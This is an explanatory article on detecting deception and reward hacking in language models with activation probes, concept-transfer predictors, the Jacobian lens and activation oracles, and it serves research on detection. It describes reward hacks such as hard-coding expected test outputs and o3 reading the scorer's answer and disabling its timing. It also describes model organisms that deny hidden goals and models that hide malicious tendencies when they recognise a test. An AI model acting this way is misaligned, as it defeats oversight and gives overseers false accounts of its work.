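# Using predictors of internal reasoning to detect deception and reward hacking in language models

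## Probes, internal reasoning, and the two behaviours to be detected

A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing text and predicts some property from them, such as whether a passage is about ambition or whether the model believes what it has just written. Researchers have long used probes to find out whether models encode parts of speech or verb tense. AI safety researchers want to use them for the harder job of detecting when a model deceives people or cheats on its tasks. One proposal is to train probes on cases where researchers know the model's internal reasoning, and then apply them to deception and to the kind of cheating called reward hacking, where researchers usually do not know it.

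### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. These vectors are the model's activations, and a reader of the output never sees them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of component: one processes information within a single token position, and the other, called attention, moves information between positions. Because of attention, the vector at the last token of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence, and many probes read only that vector. Llama-3-8B, a small open model studied in *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore produces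 32,000 vectors, or about 131 million numbers.

The linear probe takes one of these vectors, *h*, and computes

score = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *w* is a vector of weights the same length as *h*. The product *w*·*h* multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and *b* is a single number that shifts the total. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any total z to a number between 0 and 1. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses this formula as its baseline deception detector and treats the score as the probability of deception.

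Suppose activations had only two numbers, and training had produced *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1. For *h* = (2, −1) the total is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82. For *h* = (0, 1) the total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which gives about 0.38. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies the property as present in the first case and absent in the second. The points where the total is zero form a straight line that separates the two classifications. In 4,096 dimensions the arithmetic is the same, but the boundary is a flat surface instead of a line.

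The weights come from labelled examples. For the concept of ambition, Abdelwahab and colleagues generated 11,854 short texts in matched pairs. One text in each pair expresses ambition ("I aim to reach a million followers this year"), and the other keeps the sentence structure but drops the ambition. The researchers fed every text to the model, kept one activation vector per text from a given layer, and labelled it. They then fitted the weights to give high scores to one group and low scores to the other, and measured accuracy on texts they had not used for fitting. The pairing matters because a probe will use any difference that separates the two groups, so if the ambitious texts were longer on average, it could learn to detect length instead of ambition.

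In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a larger probe, which is a small neural network that reads many tokens and layers together. Like a linear probe, it turns activations into a score and depends on labelled examples.

### Internal reasoning and chain of thought

Internal reasoning is intermediate computation that affects a model's output, whether or not the model writes it down. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the phrase, or it might work out Texas first and then the capital of Texas. The researchers found the activity that corresponds to Texas and replaced it with the activity that corresponds to California, and the model then answered "Sacramento". This swap shows that the model uses the information about Texas, whereas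 a probe alone could show only that the information is present. The researchers' tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Chain of thought is the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. It can expose internal reasoning that the answer hides. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to hold a secret belief that its user is female. When asked to translate a sentence into French, the model noted the user's gender in its chain of thought and chose feminine word forms. When asked directly what it believed about the user's gender, it wrote in its chain of thought that it knew and should deny knowing, then told the user that it had no information. But a chain of thought isn't guaranteed to be this complete. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda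 (2026) found that many frontier models do useful computation that leaves no interpretable trace in their text.

An internal-reasoning predictor is any tool that reads a model's activations and predicts what the model is considering, what it believes or what it will do. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, built a probe that predicts what a model will do. In his experiments, one AI agent presses another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as an access token. The probe reads the second agent's activations just before each reply and predicts whether that reply will contain the secret.

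### Deception and reward hacking

To deceive someone is to cause, or try to cause, them to believe something false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, a narrower and more dangerous form in which an AI system systematically tries to create a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Applying that definition requires a claim about the system's goals, so many researchers look instead for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model makes while believing them false. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this, and acknowledge that it leaves out deceptive intent and statements that are misleading but true. For example, if a model runs a test suite, sees half the tests fail, and reports only that it "ran the full test suite", the report doesn't count because it is true. The definition also excludes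 honest mistakes, since the model believes what it is saying.

One of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained provides an example of a knowing falsehood. It is a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known trait so that they can test detectors on it. When its instructions identify the user as a business customer, it answers questions about computer hardware by steering the user towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional company. It denies having this goal when asked. A second model without the goal can truthfully give the same denial, word for word, so no one could tell from the text alone which reply is false.

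Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward while failing the task that the reward was meant to measure. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, traces it to the use of proxies in training, as when developers want working code but reward code that passes its tests, which faulty code can also do. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that returns the *n*th prime number and checks it with two tests, which expect 11 for *n* = 5 and 29 for *n* = 10. A program that only returns 11 when *n* is 5 and 29 when *n* is 10 passes both tests but cannot find the sixth prime. Programmers call this hard-coding, and language models do it in practice. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes an agent that opens the file of test cases, finds the expected outputs, and writes code that returns them without computing anything.

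*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) does not count ordinary solutions as reward hacking just because they are wrong, incomplete or slow. It also excludes code that handles small inputs separately as part of a real algorithm. Both exclusions apply even when the model's own description of its shortcut includes the word "hack".

Other reward hacks tamper with the scoring itself. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes one in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a numerical calculation. o3's program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism the scorer needed to time the program properly. METR then asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no in all 10 tries. Such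 answers give researchers some reason to hope that a model's activations distinguish a hack from an honest attempt.

Deception and reward hacking overlap only partly. A model that hard-codes its answers and reports that it has solved the problem has done both, whereas one that explains the hard-coding in a comment has hacked the reward without lying. METR found that models often described their hacks accurately. Even a detector that caught every statement a model knew to be false would therefore miss some reward hacking. It would also miss a model that keeps its goal secret by never mentioning it.

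### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A probe returns a score, and its users choose a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of bad cases that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Raghav set his threshold so that 5% of replies in harmless conversations would exceed it. At that setting, the probe caught 82% of the replies in which one of his two models leaked the secret.

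AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counted as half. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.6, and three innocent ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one innocent case, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 0.8 catches one of the two bad cases and flags no innocent ones, while a threshold of 0.5 catches both bad cases but also flags one of the three innocent ones. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

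Two detectors with similar AUROC can perform quite differently in use, because AUROC also averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared a probe with a text monitor (a language model that judges another model from its visible text) on agents pursuing hidden tasks. The two had fairly close AUROC, but at a 1% false positive rate the probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of one agent's bad steps than the monitor did.

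Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if bad cases are rare. Imagine a detector that catches 98% of bad cases and flags 1% of innocent ones, and let 1 case in 1,000 be bad. Among 100,000 cases there are 100 bad ones, of which the detector catches 98. There are also 99,900 innocent ones, of which it flags 999. That makes 1,097 alarms, and only 98 of them, about 9%, are correct. In general,

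share of alarms that are correct = *d p* / (*d p* + *f* (1 − *p*))

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad. If 1 case in 10 were bad, the same detector would be right in about 92% of its alarms, with no change in its AUROC. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point about defences against deepfakes. There, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with only 1 harmless interaction in 1,000 is still wrong in more than half of its interventions when 1 interaction in 1,000 is an attack.

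For reward hacking, the base rate depends heavily on the task. METR found that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one suite of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could see the whole scoring function. About 41% of the imaginary detector's alarms would be correct on the first suite, and about 98% on the second. A monitor that checks every reply is also more likely to raise a false alarm in a long conversation. At a 5% false positive rate, 20 harmless replies would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time if the errors were independent. Raghav found that stopping an agent at its first alarm would halt most harmless conversations.

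### The shortage of labels

Fitting a probe and measuring its accuracy both require correct labels. Anyone can read a sentence and judge whether it is about ambition, but labelling a reply as a knowing falsehood requires knowing what the model believed when it wrote the reply, and labelling it as strategic deception also requires knowing what the model was trying to achieve. The deception and hidden motives that the probe is supposed to detect are therefore among the hardest things for outsiders to label. A common substitute is to ask the same question with and without pressure to lie, and to count a changed answer as a lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, did this and then had a second model review the labels with full information about each case; about 25% of them changed. Hard-coded test answers are easier to spot in a program,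 but it is not clear from the code whether the model understood them as cheating.

Researchers have responded to the shortage in four ways. Some would train probes on reasoning they can verify, such as the step from Dallas to Texas, and expect the probes to transfer to deception and reward hacking. Smith and colleagues think researchers first need confidently labelled examples of deception, because without them nobody can tell whether a detector works. Others expect different kinds of deception to look different inside a model, and would build a separate detector for each. Still others would rely on the model's text. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, a monitor that read the chain of thought beat the probes on models trained to lie, though partly because the researchers had selected models whose chain of thought revealed what they believed.

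## The case for training on known reasoning and transferring to deception and reward hacking

Training on known reasoning would postpone the need for labelled examples of deception. Researchers can often establish that a model was considering Texas, or keeping a secret word, because they set up the case themselves or because they can alter the computation and see the answer change. If models represent what they are considering in a similar way across subjects, a predictor could learn that format from cases where the reasoning is known and then work on cases where it is not. *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks* gives an example where this would matter. An AI that manages a city's energy grid comes to put its own efficiency ahead of the city's needs, and pursues that goal through reasoning its overseers do not detect. The hope is that traces of this reasoning remain in the AI's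 internals.

### The design, step by step

The design starts with concepts whose presence in the model's reasoning researchers can check, such as concepts they plant themselves. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) secret. Some copies gave clues without saying the word, and others mostly refused to discuss it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) instead prohibits the model from mentioning a concept and discards every reply that mentions it anyway. Planted secrets probably give cleaner cases, since a prompt that forbids a concept normally has to evoke it, and a probe may detect only that effect of the prompt. Some labels need no planting. For example, one task in *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* is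 to predict when a model will stop reasoning, which researchers can check by letting it finish.

Researchers then record activations from these cases and from matched cases that lack the concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues warn that even with careful matching, subtle patterns in their paired texts may still give the label away. They also warn that their accuracy may overstate how well the probes would do on other writing, because their test texts came from the same generated data as their training texts. They name safety monitoring with a larger set of concepts as future work.

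After collecting the activations, researchers train a predictor on some of the concepts and test it on the rest. This concept-transfer test holds out whole concepts, so a probe trained on ambition, envy and patience has to detect greed without any labelled examples of greed. Most probe studies hold out only texts, training a probe to detect ambition in some passages and testing it on others.

Only a predictor that passes this test is then used to detect deception or reward hacking. For the model that steers business customers towards Bird Labs and denies having that goal, the predictor would check whether the concept of concealing a goal is active while the model writes its denial. The model that gives the same denial truthfully would be the comparison. For the hard-coded prime numbers, the predictor would check whether the model is considering the tests' expected outputs before it writes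 the lines that return them.

Training on known reasoning first can show researchers that the method is failing before they have labeled any deception. If predictors cannot transfer from envy to greed, there is little reason to expect them to transfer to deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception and tested them on more realistic deception, so they needed deception labels from the start.

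*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an early design similar to this one, and an objection that still applies to both. In its example, an AI guards a diamond and can predict what the vault's camera will show. If a thief replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera, the video would look fine, but the AI's internal model would include the tampering. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a component that reads the AI's internal computation and answers questions about the vault. Humans would train the reporter only on situations simple enough for them to be confident of the right answer, and hope that it still answers honestly in situations they cannot follow.

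Their objection is that two different reporters would do equally well in training. One translates what the AI's internal model contains into human terms, and the other predicts what a human would conclude from the video. The two give identical answers as long as the humans are right, so nothing in the training data favours the translator. Their answers differ when tampering fools the humans, which is the case the reporter was meant to handle.

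The same ambiguity affects a concept-transfer probe. It may learn to detect what the model is considering, or what an attentive person would guess from the text, since the activations encode both. Testing on held-out concepts does not distinguish these possibilities, because a probe that tracks the apparent meaning of the text could also do well on a held-out concept such as greed. Researchers need test cases in which the model's internal reasoning differs from what the text suggests, so secret words are more useful than ordinary passages about ambition.

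### One direction for all concepts, or one for each

The predictor can take two forms, which rest on different assumptions. The first, a shared-direction probe, is an ordinary linear probe, sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), with the same weights for every concept. It returns a single number, so it cannot identify which concept is present, but it can learn a property that all the positive training cases share, for example that the statement is true or that the model is withholding something. This probe assumes that the model represents the property along the same direction in every subject, from group theory to hardware sales. Smith and colleagues doubt that deception works like this. By default, they expect simpler kinds of deception to each have their own mechanism.

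A concept-conditioned probe takes a second input, a vector *e* that represents the concept in question:

score = sigmoid(*h*ᵀ*We* + *b*)

Here *W* is a matrix learned during training. Multiplying *W* by *e* produces a direction for that concept, and the rest of the formula is a linear probe along that direction. The formula therefore gives a different linear probe for each concept, including concepts that were not in the training data.

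Suppose again that vectors have only two entries. Training on two concepts, with *e* = (1, 0) and *e* = (0, 1), has produced a *W* that doubles the first entry of *e* and leaves the second alone, and *b* = −1. For an activation *h* = (1, 3), the first concept has the direction (2, 0), a total of 2 − 1 = 1 and a score of about 0.73. The second has the direction (0, 1), a total of 3 − 1 = 2 and a score of about 0.88. An unseen concept with *e* = (0.5, −0.5) has the direction (1, −0.5) and a total of 1 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5. Its score is about 0.18, so the probe classifies it as absent without having been trained on any examples of it.

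This assumes that one linear rule maps a concept's representation to the direction the model uses when it reasons with that concept. Different concepts may have entirely different directions, as long as the same rule produces them. This approach needs many more weights than a shared-direction probe. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, a shared-direction probe has 4,097 parameters, while *W* alone has about 16.8 million if *e* is as long as *h*.

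The training concepts also limit where the rule applies. Fifty concepts give 50 vectors *e*, which span at most 50 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the training data do not determine how *W* should act on the rest. If the vector for deception lies mostly in those other dimensions, its score depends on arbitrary choices in the fitting procedure. So a concept-conditioned probe needs many varied training concepts, including some close to deception.

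*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) uses a very simple version that needs no fitting. To find where a model is reasoning about the astronaut Sally Ride, it feeds the model her name, takes the activation at the last token, and subtracts the activations for random words to get *e*. It then compares *e* with the model's activation *h* at each point of a reasoning trace in encoded text, using cosine similarity, which is *h*·*e* divided by the lengths of both vectors. Apart from the scaling, this is the same as setting *W* to the identity matrix. In the middle layers, the similarity peaked where the encoded text discussed the concept. The method works for anything with a name, but it assumes that reading about a concept and reasoning with it produce similar activations.

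### A held-out test on mathematical structures

Mathematics suits the concept-transfer test because its concepts have exact definitions, so the labels are beyond dispute. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, November 2026) tested whether a probe could judge statements about a mathematical structure that was missing from the probe's training data. One of the structures was the abelian group, a group in which the order of combining two elements doesn't change the result. The integers form an abelian group under addition (for example, 3 + 5 = 5 + 3). The rearrangements of three objects form a non-abelian group, because swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from swapping the last two first.

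Gangloff used the templates "x is a c" and "x is not a c" to write 2,604 statements covering 18 mathematical objects. In 264 of them, x narrowly fails to be a c, like the group of rearrangements just described. For each structure, he trained a linear probe on the last-token activations from statements about all the other structures, then tested it on statements about the one left out. On the difficult task of telling true statements from near misses, the probe reached an AUROC of about 0.85 on a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on a 32-billion-parameter one.

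The same classifier on word counts scored 0.20, far enough below 0.5 to mean that it mostly ranked the statements in reverse, so the word patterns it learned from the other structures were misleading for the new one. When Gangloff held out an object instead of a structure, it scored 0.58, slightly better than guessing.

Success on a structure missing from the training data implies a shared representation. If the model recorded the truth of statements along a different, unrelated direction for each structure, weights fitted to rings, fields and trees would not separate true from false statements about abelian groups, and the AUROC would be near 0.5. A high score requires true and false statements about the missing structure to differ along a direction the probe learned from the other structures.

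A probe could also succeed from the object alone, because some objects belong to many structures. Gangloff tested this by averaging out the information about the structure and keeping the information about the object, and the AUROC fell to between 0.41 and 0.43. He also compared pairs of statements about the same structure, one with an object that belongs to it and one with an object that does not. The probe ranked all 72 pairs correctly on the larger model, and 66 or 68 on the smaller one, depending on the layer.

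This is good evidence for a shared direction, though from a narrow test. The same objects and templates appear in training and testing, and when the abelian group is left out of training, the closely related group and ring remain. The probe also detects only one property, whether a statement is true. Gangloff attributes its success to a truth direction common to all the structures, of the kind researchers had reported before 2025. The result therefore supports the shared-direction probe but does not test the concept-conditioned one. A detector of knowing falsehoods could use a truth direction to determine whether the model represents a statement as true, then compare that with what the model asserted. A truth direction alone would not be enough to detect a hidden goal or a hard-coded test answer.

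Gangloff's other experiments are relevant to the choice of *e*. A common way to represent a concept is to average the activations over texts about it and subtract the average over other texts. He found that these vectors reflect how closely two structures are related but not which one includes the other, and that word statistics from the same texts capture the closeness at least as well. When he used the vectors to decide which objects belong to a structure, the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.67. Averages taken instead from questions about the objects, at the last token of the object's name, reached 0.82 to 0.89 on such questions. A concept-conditioned probe given the usual text-based vector as *e* could therefore lack information that the model has.

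### Predicting behaviour before it appears in the text

Researchers can also get checkable labels from a model's future behaviour by letting the model continue and seeing what it does. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, did this for four open reasoning models and six behaviours, including refusing harmful requests, obeying instructions planted in a document, and siding with a user who is wrong. They cut each response after every sentence, let the model finish it ten times from that point, and counted how often the behaviour followed. If the model complied with a harmful request in seven of the ten continuations after a sentence, that sentence got the label 0.7.

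The labels show how late models make some decisions. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to different outcomes on different attempts. For one prompt, a response that opened with "Okay, so I need to" had a 70% chance of ending in compliance, compared with 40% for one that opened with "Alright, so I need to". A linear probe on the activation at the end of each sentence predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy.

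Kortukov and colleagues then trained an identical probe only on activations from the final answers, where the behaviour had already appeared in the text. This probe was much worse at predicting the outcome from earlier sentences, though the gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning and disappeared in the answers. This matters for transfer because many deception probes are trained on finished lies. Such a probe may detect a lie once it is written but give no warning during the reasoning that leads to it. Researchers who want early warning should train probes on the reasoning that precedes the behaviour.

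Kortukov and colleagues also used the predictions to make one model side with the user less often. They had the model write several candidates for each sentence and kept the one with the lowest predicted chance of siding with the user. The share of responses that sided with the user fell from about 70% to 14%.

A probe can also produce a running estimate. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) applied a probe at every token of the reasoning in seven reasoning models to predict whether the final reply would be harmful, and called the resulting curve a probe trajectory. Single-token readings were unreliable because they jumped by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Pooling, which kept the highest value so far for each entry of the probe's internal vector, raised average AUROC on one test set from 0.72 with the last token alone to 0.925. Features of the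 curve's shape, such as its trend and volatility, helped most where a single pooled score did badly.

In a part of this experiment that resembles the transfer proposal, Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained some probes without using the model's own behaviour. They used a template to ask the model whether texts from existing datasets were harmful, and took the labels from those datasets. The probes then predicted whether the model's own replies would be harmful, with an AUROC of 0.96 on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 0.97 for probes trained on the model's real responses. The gap was wider on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, at 0.86 compared with 0.96. Probes trained on known labels from one setting can evidently make useful predictions in another, at least when the concept stays the same.

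Even then, transfer can fail. With the same Gemma model, a harmfulness probe trained on one dataset had an AUROC of 0.31 on a second, which is worse than guessing. Chrabąszcz and colleagues recovered most of the loss by training a classifier on trajectories from the second dataset, but that requires labels for the new setting, which are missing for deception. They also looked at the cases that matter most for monitoring, where the written reasoning looked safe but the reply was harmful. These made up 3% to 12% of the samples, and the probes caught roughly 40% of them at a 5% false positive rate.

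Comparing probes with simple text statistics is important in all such work, because activations encode the words the model has already written. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested several methods on reasoning traces unlike the training data. A method based on word frequencies scored well above chance, and both it and probes that weigh many tokens scored slightly higher than text monitors.

### Readers that answer in words

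Other tools output words or a list of concepts instead of the probe's single score. They are more ambitious versions of the concept-conditioned probe, in which either the user names the concept in a question or the tool names it unprompted.

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original's activations. They gave the original model an instruction such as "be a pirate", recorded its activations on an unrelated request, and trained the copy to answer questions like "What is the model's goal?" They often withheld the activations from the instruction itself, because the copy could otherwise have learned to repeat it. This test was also held out, since the original played people and characters who did not appear in the copy's training. Using only the activations on the user's messages, the copy identified the role 10.8 percentage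 points more often on average than GPT-4 did from the whole conversation. A linear probe could not have done this task, because the possible roles must be specified in advance.

Free-text answers about a model's activations are hard to check, so *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) limits the information used to produce them. An encoder turns each activation vector into at most 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and a decoder answers questions from those concepts alone. The encoder does not receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions. Readers can then check an answer against the concepts behind it. For example, when a model refused a harmful request, its stated reason was usually the user's safety. The decoder's answer was legal liability instead, and concepts related to liability were active.

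Huang and colleagues trained their system on 78 attributes that a model might assume about its user and held out two, gender and age. With enough training data, the system did about as well on these two as a LatentQA system with access to the full activations. The concepts in its dictionary can be odd. In one case where the model assumed the user was male, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

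The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026), needs no concept labels. It measures how a small change to one layer's activations would change the final layer's activations at the same token and later ones. These effects, averaged over a thousand prompts, form a matrix *J* for each layer. Multiplying an activation *h* by *J* and applying the model's normal output step gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation disposes the model to say, now or later. If *u* is the model's output vector for a word, the word's score before normalisation is *u*ᵀ*Jh*, which equals *h*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*u*. This is the formula of the concept-conditioned probe with *W* = *J*ᵀ and *e* = *u*, except that *W* is computed from the model itself and not from labelled examples.

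In models with known faults, the lens brought up words related to those faults. Researchers had trained one model to favor whatever its scoring system was biased toward, a fault close to reward hacking, and the lens brought up "reward" and "bias". In another model, which tended to write malicious code, it brought up "secretly" and "trick". But suggestive words are easy to find after the fact in a large vocabulary, and a working monitor would need a threshold and a false positive rate measured on innocent cases.

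The basic lens also covers only single-token concepts. It finds concepts the model is likely to put into words, which may not be all the concepts it uses. Gangloff compared the directions that make a model write a mathematical term with the average activations on texts about that term, and found them nearly at right angles. The directions and average activations overlapped more for emotions.

Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, much as in LatentQA. Bersia and Gaintseva used their secret-word models to test whether an oracle improves when it trains on the model it will later inspect, and found that it got worse. On models that gave clues and had trained only on the secret-word task, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret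 and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. The failure was specific to the word that the oracle's training model had kept secret. When one model kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret, an oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" and report "moon", and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the opposite.

The oracle's activations still encoded the secret word, even though the oracle failed to say it. A linear probe on those activations could identify the word far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effects of fine-tuning from the oracle's middle layers, the correct word became more probable again. If an oracle is trained on a model suspected of having a hidden goal, the goal might be present in all the training activations, just as the secret word was, and the oracle might learn to leave it out. An oracle trained on an earlier version of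 the model would be safer, and a linear probe is a useful check on either oracle.

Oracles and similar tools can also report reasoning that did not happen. A natural language autoencoder has one component that describes an activation in words and another that rebuilds the activation from the description, which is meant to keep the description accurate. Researchers applied public autoencoders to three open models that were answering competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. The descriptions sometimes mentioned a plausible method or an intermediate value but seldom gave a coherent line of thought. Another language model then made up descriptions from the problems alone, and the best of ten could match the activations as well as the real description did. An activation oracle, given activations from the problem text, wrote convincing solutions that reached the right answer,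 apparently just as often when the model it was describing got the answer badly wrong. The oracle had probably recovered the problem from the activations and solved it itself.

A linear probe is too simple to solve a competition problem, so its predictions cannot come from solving the problem itself. This is an advantage over tools that describe activations in text, because a probe's success is better evidence that the information was already in the model's activations.

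### From readable to computed

The proposal assumes that if a probe can read a concept from a model's activations, the model was reasoning with that concept. Many researchers reject this as a general rule. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the fact that probes find correlations, not causes, as one of the main difficulties of probing. Bersia and Gaintseva give an example from their own work, in which linear probes identified the secret word almost perfectly from their models' activations, even when the conversation had nothing to do with it. But activations from the same fine-tuned models appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned to recognise each model by some side effect of its fine-tuning instead of reading the word.

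The knapsack argument supports the inference for hard problems. In a knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. With ten items, there are 1,024 sets to choose from. Suppose researchers train a model to solve these problems and train a linear probe to read the solution from its activations. They then train the model to refuse the problems, and the probe still produces the right solution when the model refuses. Finding the solution takes computation, and a linear probe can do almost none of it. The model must therefore still be doing most of the computation, and the refusal training has changed only what it writes.

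Defenders can argue that the model did much of the reasoning even if, as critics suggest, it computed something else that correlates with the solution. Suppose a probe correctly predicts the remainder when the smaller prime factor of a huge number is divided by 3. The model may not represent that remainder, but it must have done much of the computation needed to factor the number.

A probe's accuracy supports the argument only on problems where a shortcut fails. A common shortcut for knapsack problems is to take the items with the most value per unit of weight first. With a weight limit of 10, one item of weight 6 and value 9, and two items of weight 5 and value 7, this shortcut takes the heaviest item and has no room for another. It ends with a value of 9, but the two lighter items together are worth 14. On many other sets of items, the shortcut finds the best answer.

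The argument is weaker for deception. Knapsack problems are hard enough that no simple signal matches the solution in every case, but the label "deceptive" often correlates with simple signals, such as a prompt that puts the model under pressure, a topic on which models tend to lie, or a defensive tone. A linear probe can detect any of these in the activations even if the model has not formed an intention to deceive. High accuracy on deception is therefore weaker evidence about the model's reasoning than equal accuracy on knapsack problems, and a predictor that detects real computation in the training concepts may rely on such signals when transferred to deception.

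Some tests help show whether a probe reads something the model computes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two. In a control task, researchers train the probe on randomly labelled words; if it does nearly as well as on the real labels, it is memorising words. In a removal test, they delete the direction the probe reads and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a probe's score back to the features inside the model that produce it, which could show whether a "deception" score comes from a representation of the listener's beliefs or from the tone of the prompt.

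Interventions of this kind have already shown that one safety-relevant concept, a model's recognition that it is being tested, affects its behaviour. With the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's researchers found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's activations during safety evaluations, a sign that it had recognised the test. When they removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed.

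## What earlier probes for truth and lying showed

The proposal to train on known reasoning builds on probe research from 2016 to 2024. Researchers first used probes to study image classifiers and grammar, then in 2022 turned to whether language models represent some statements as true and others as false. Truth is a convenient starting point because people can label "Paris is in France" without knowing anything about the model. Those labels are less useful for catching lies, since whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes.

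### Probes as measuring instruments

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes as a way to study image classifiers. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations to name the object in a picture. In the network ResNet-50, the error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. Each layer can only preserve or lose the information about the picture that the previous layer passes on, so the error fell because that information became easier for a linear classifier to use. A linear probe therefore measures whether a property is present in a simple form, and a deception probe that finds nothing may have missed deception represented in a more complicated form.

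A probe's high score can also be misleading. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network cut the probes' error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. They also warned that a probe with too many inputs might fit even random labels, which would make its readings meaningless.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test based on that warning. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

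A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy.

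*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that these control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so memorisation is the best strategy. Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a chain of thought will recover the right answer when researchers patch them into the model. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another.

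High selectivity, meaning that a probe does much better on real labels than on random ones, is not enough to show that a probe detects deception. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it indicates that the activations encode the property being probed. But a probe that only detects pressure in the prompt would also do well on real deception labels and badly on random ones. Ruling out this shortcut requires test cases in which a model under pressure stays honest.

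### Learning truth from labelled statements

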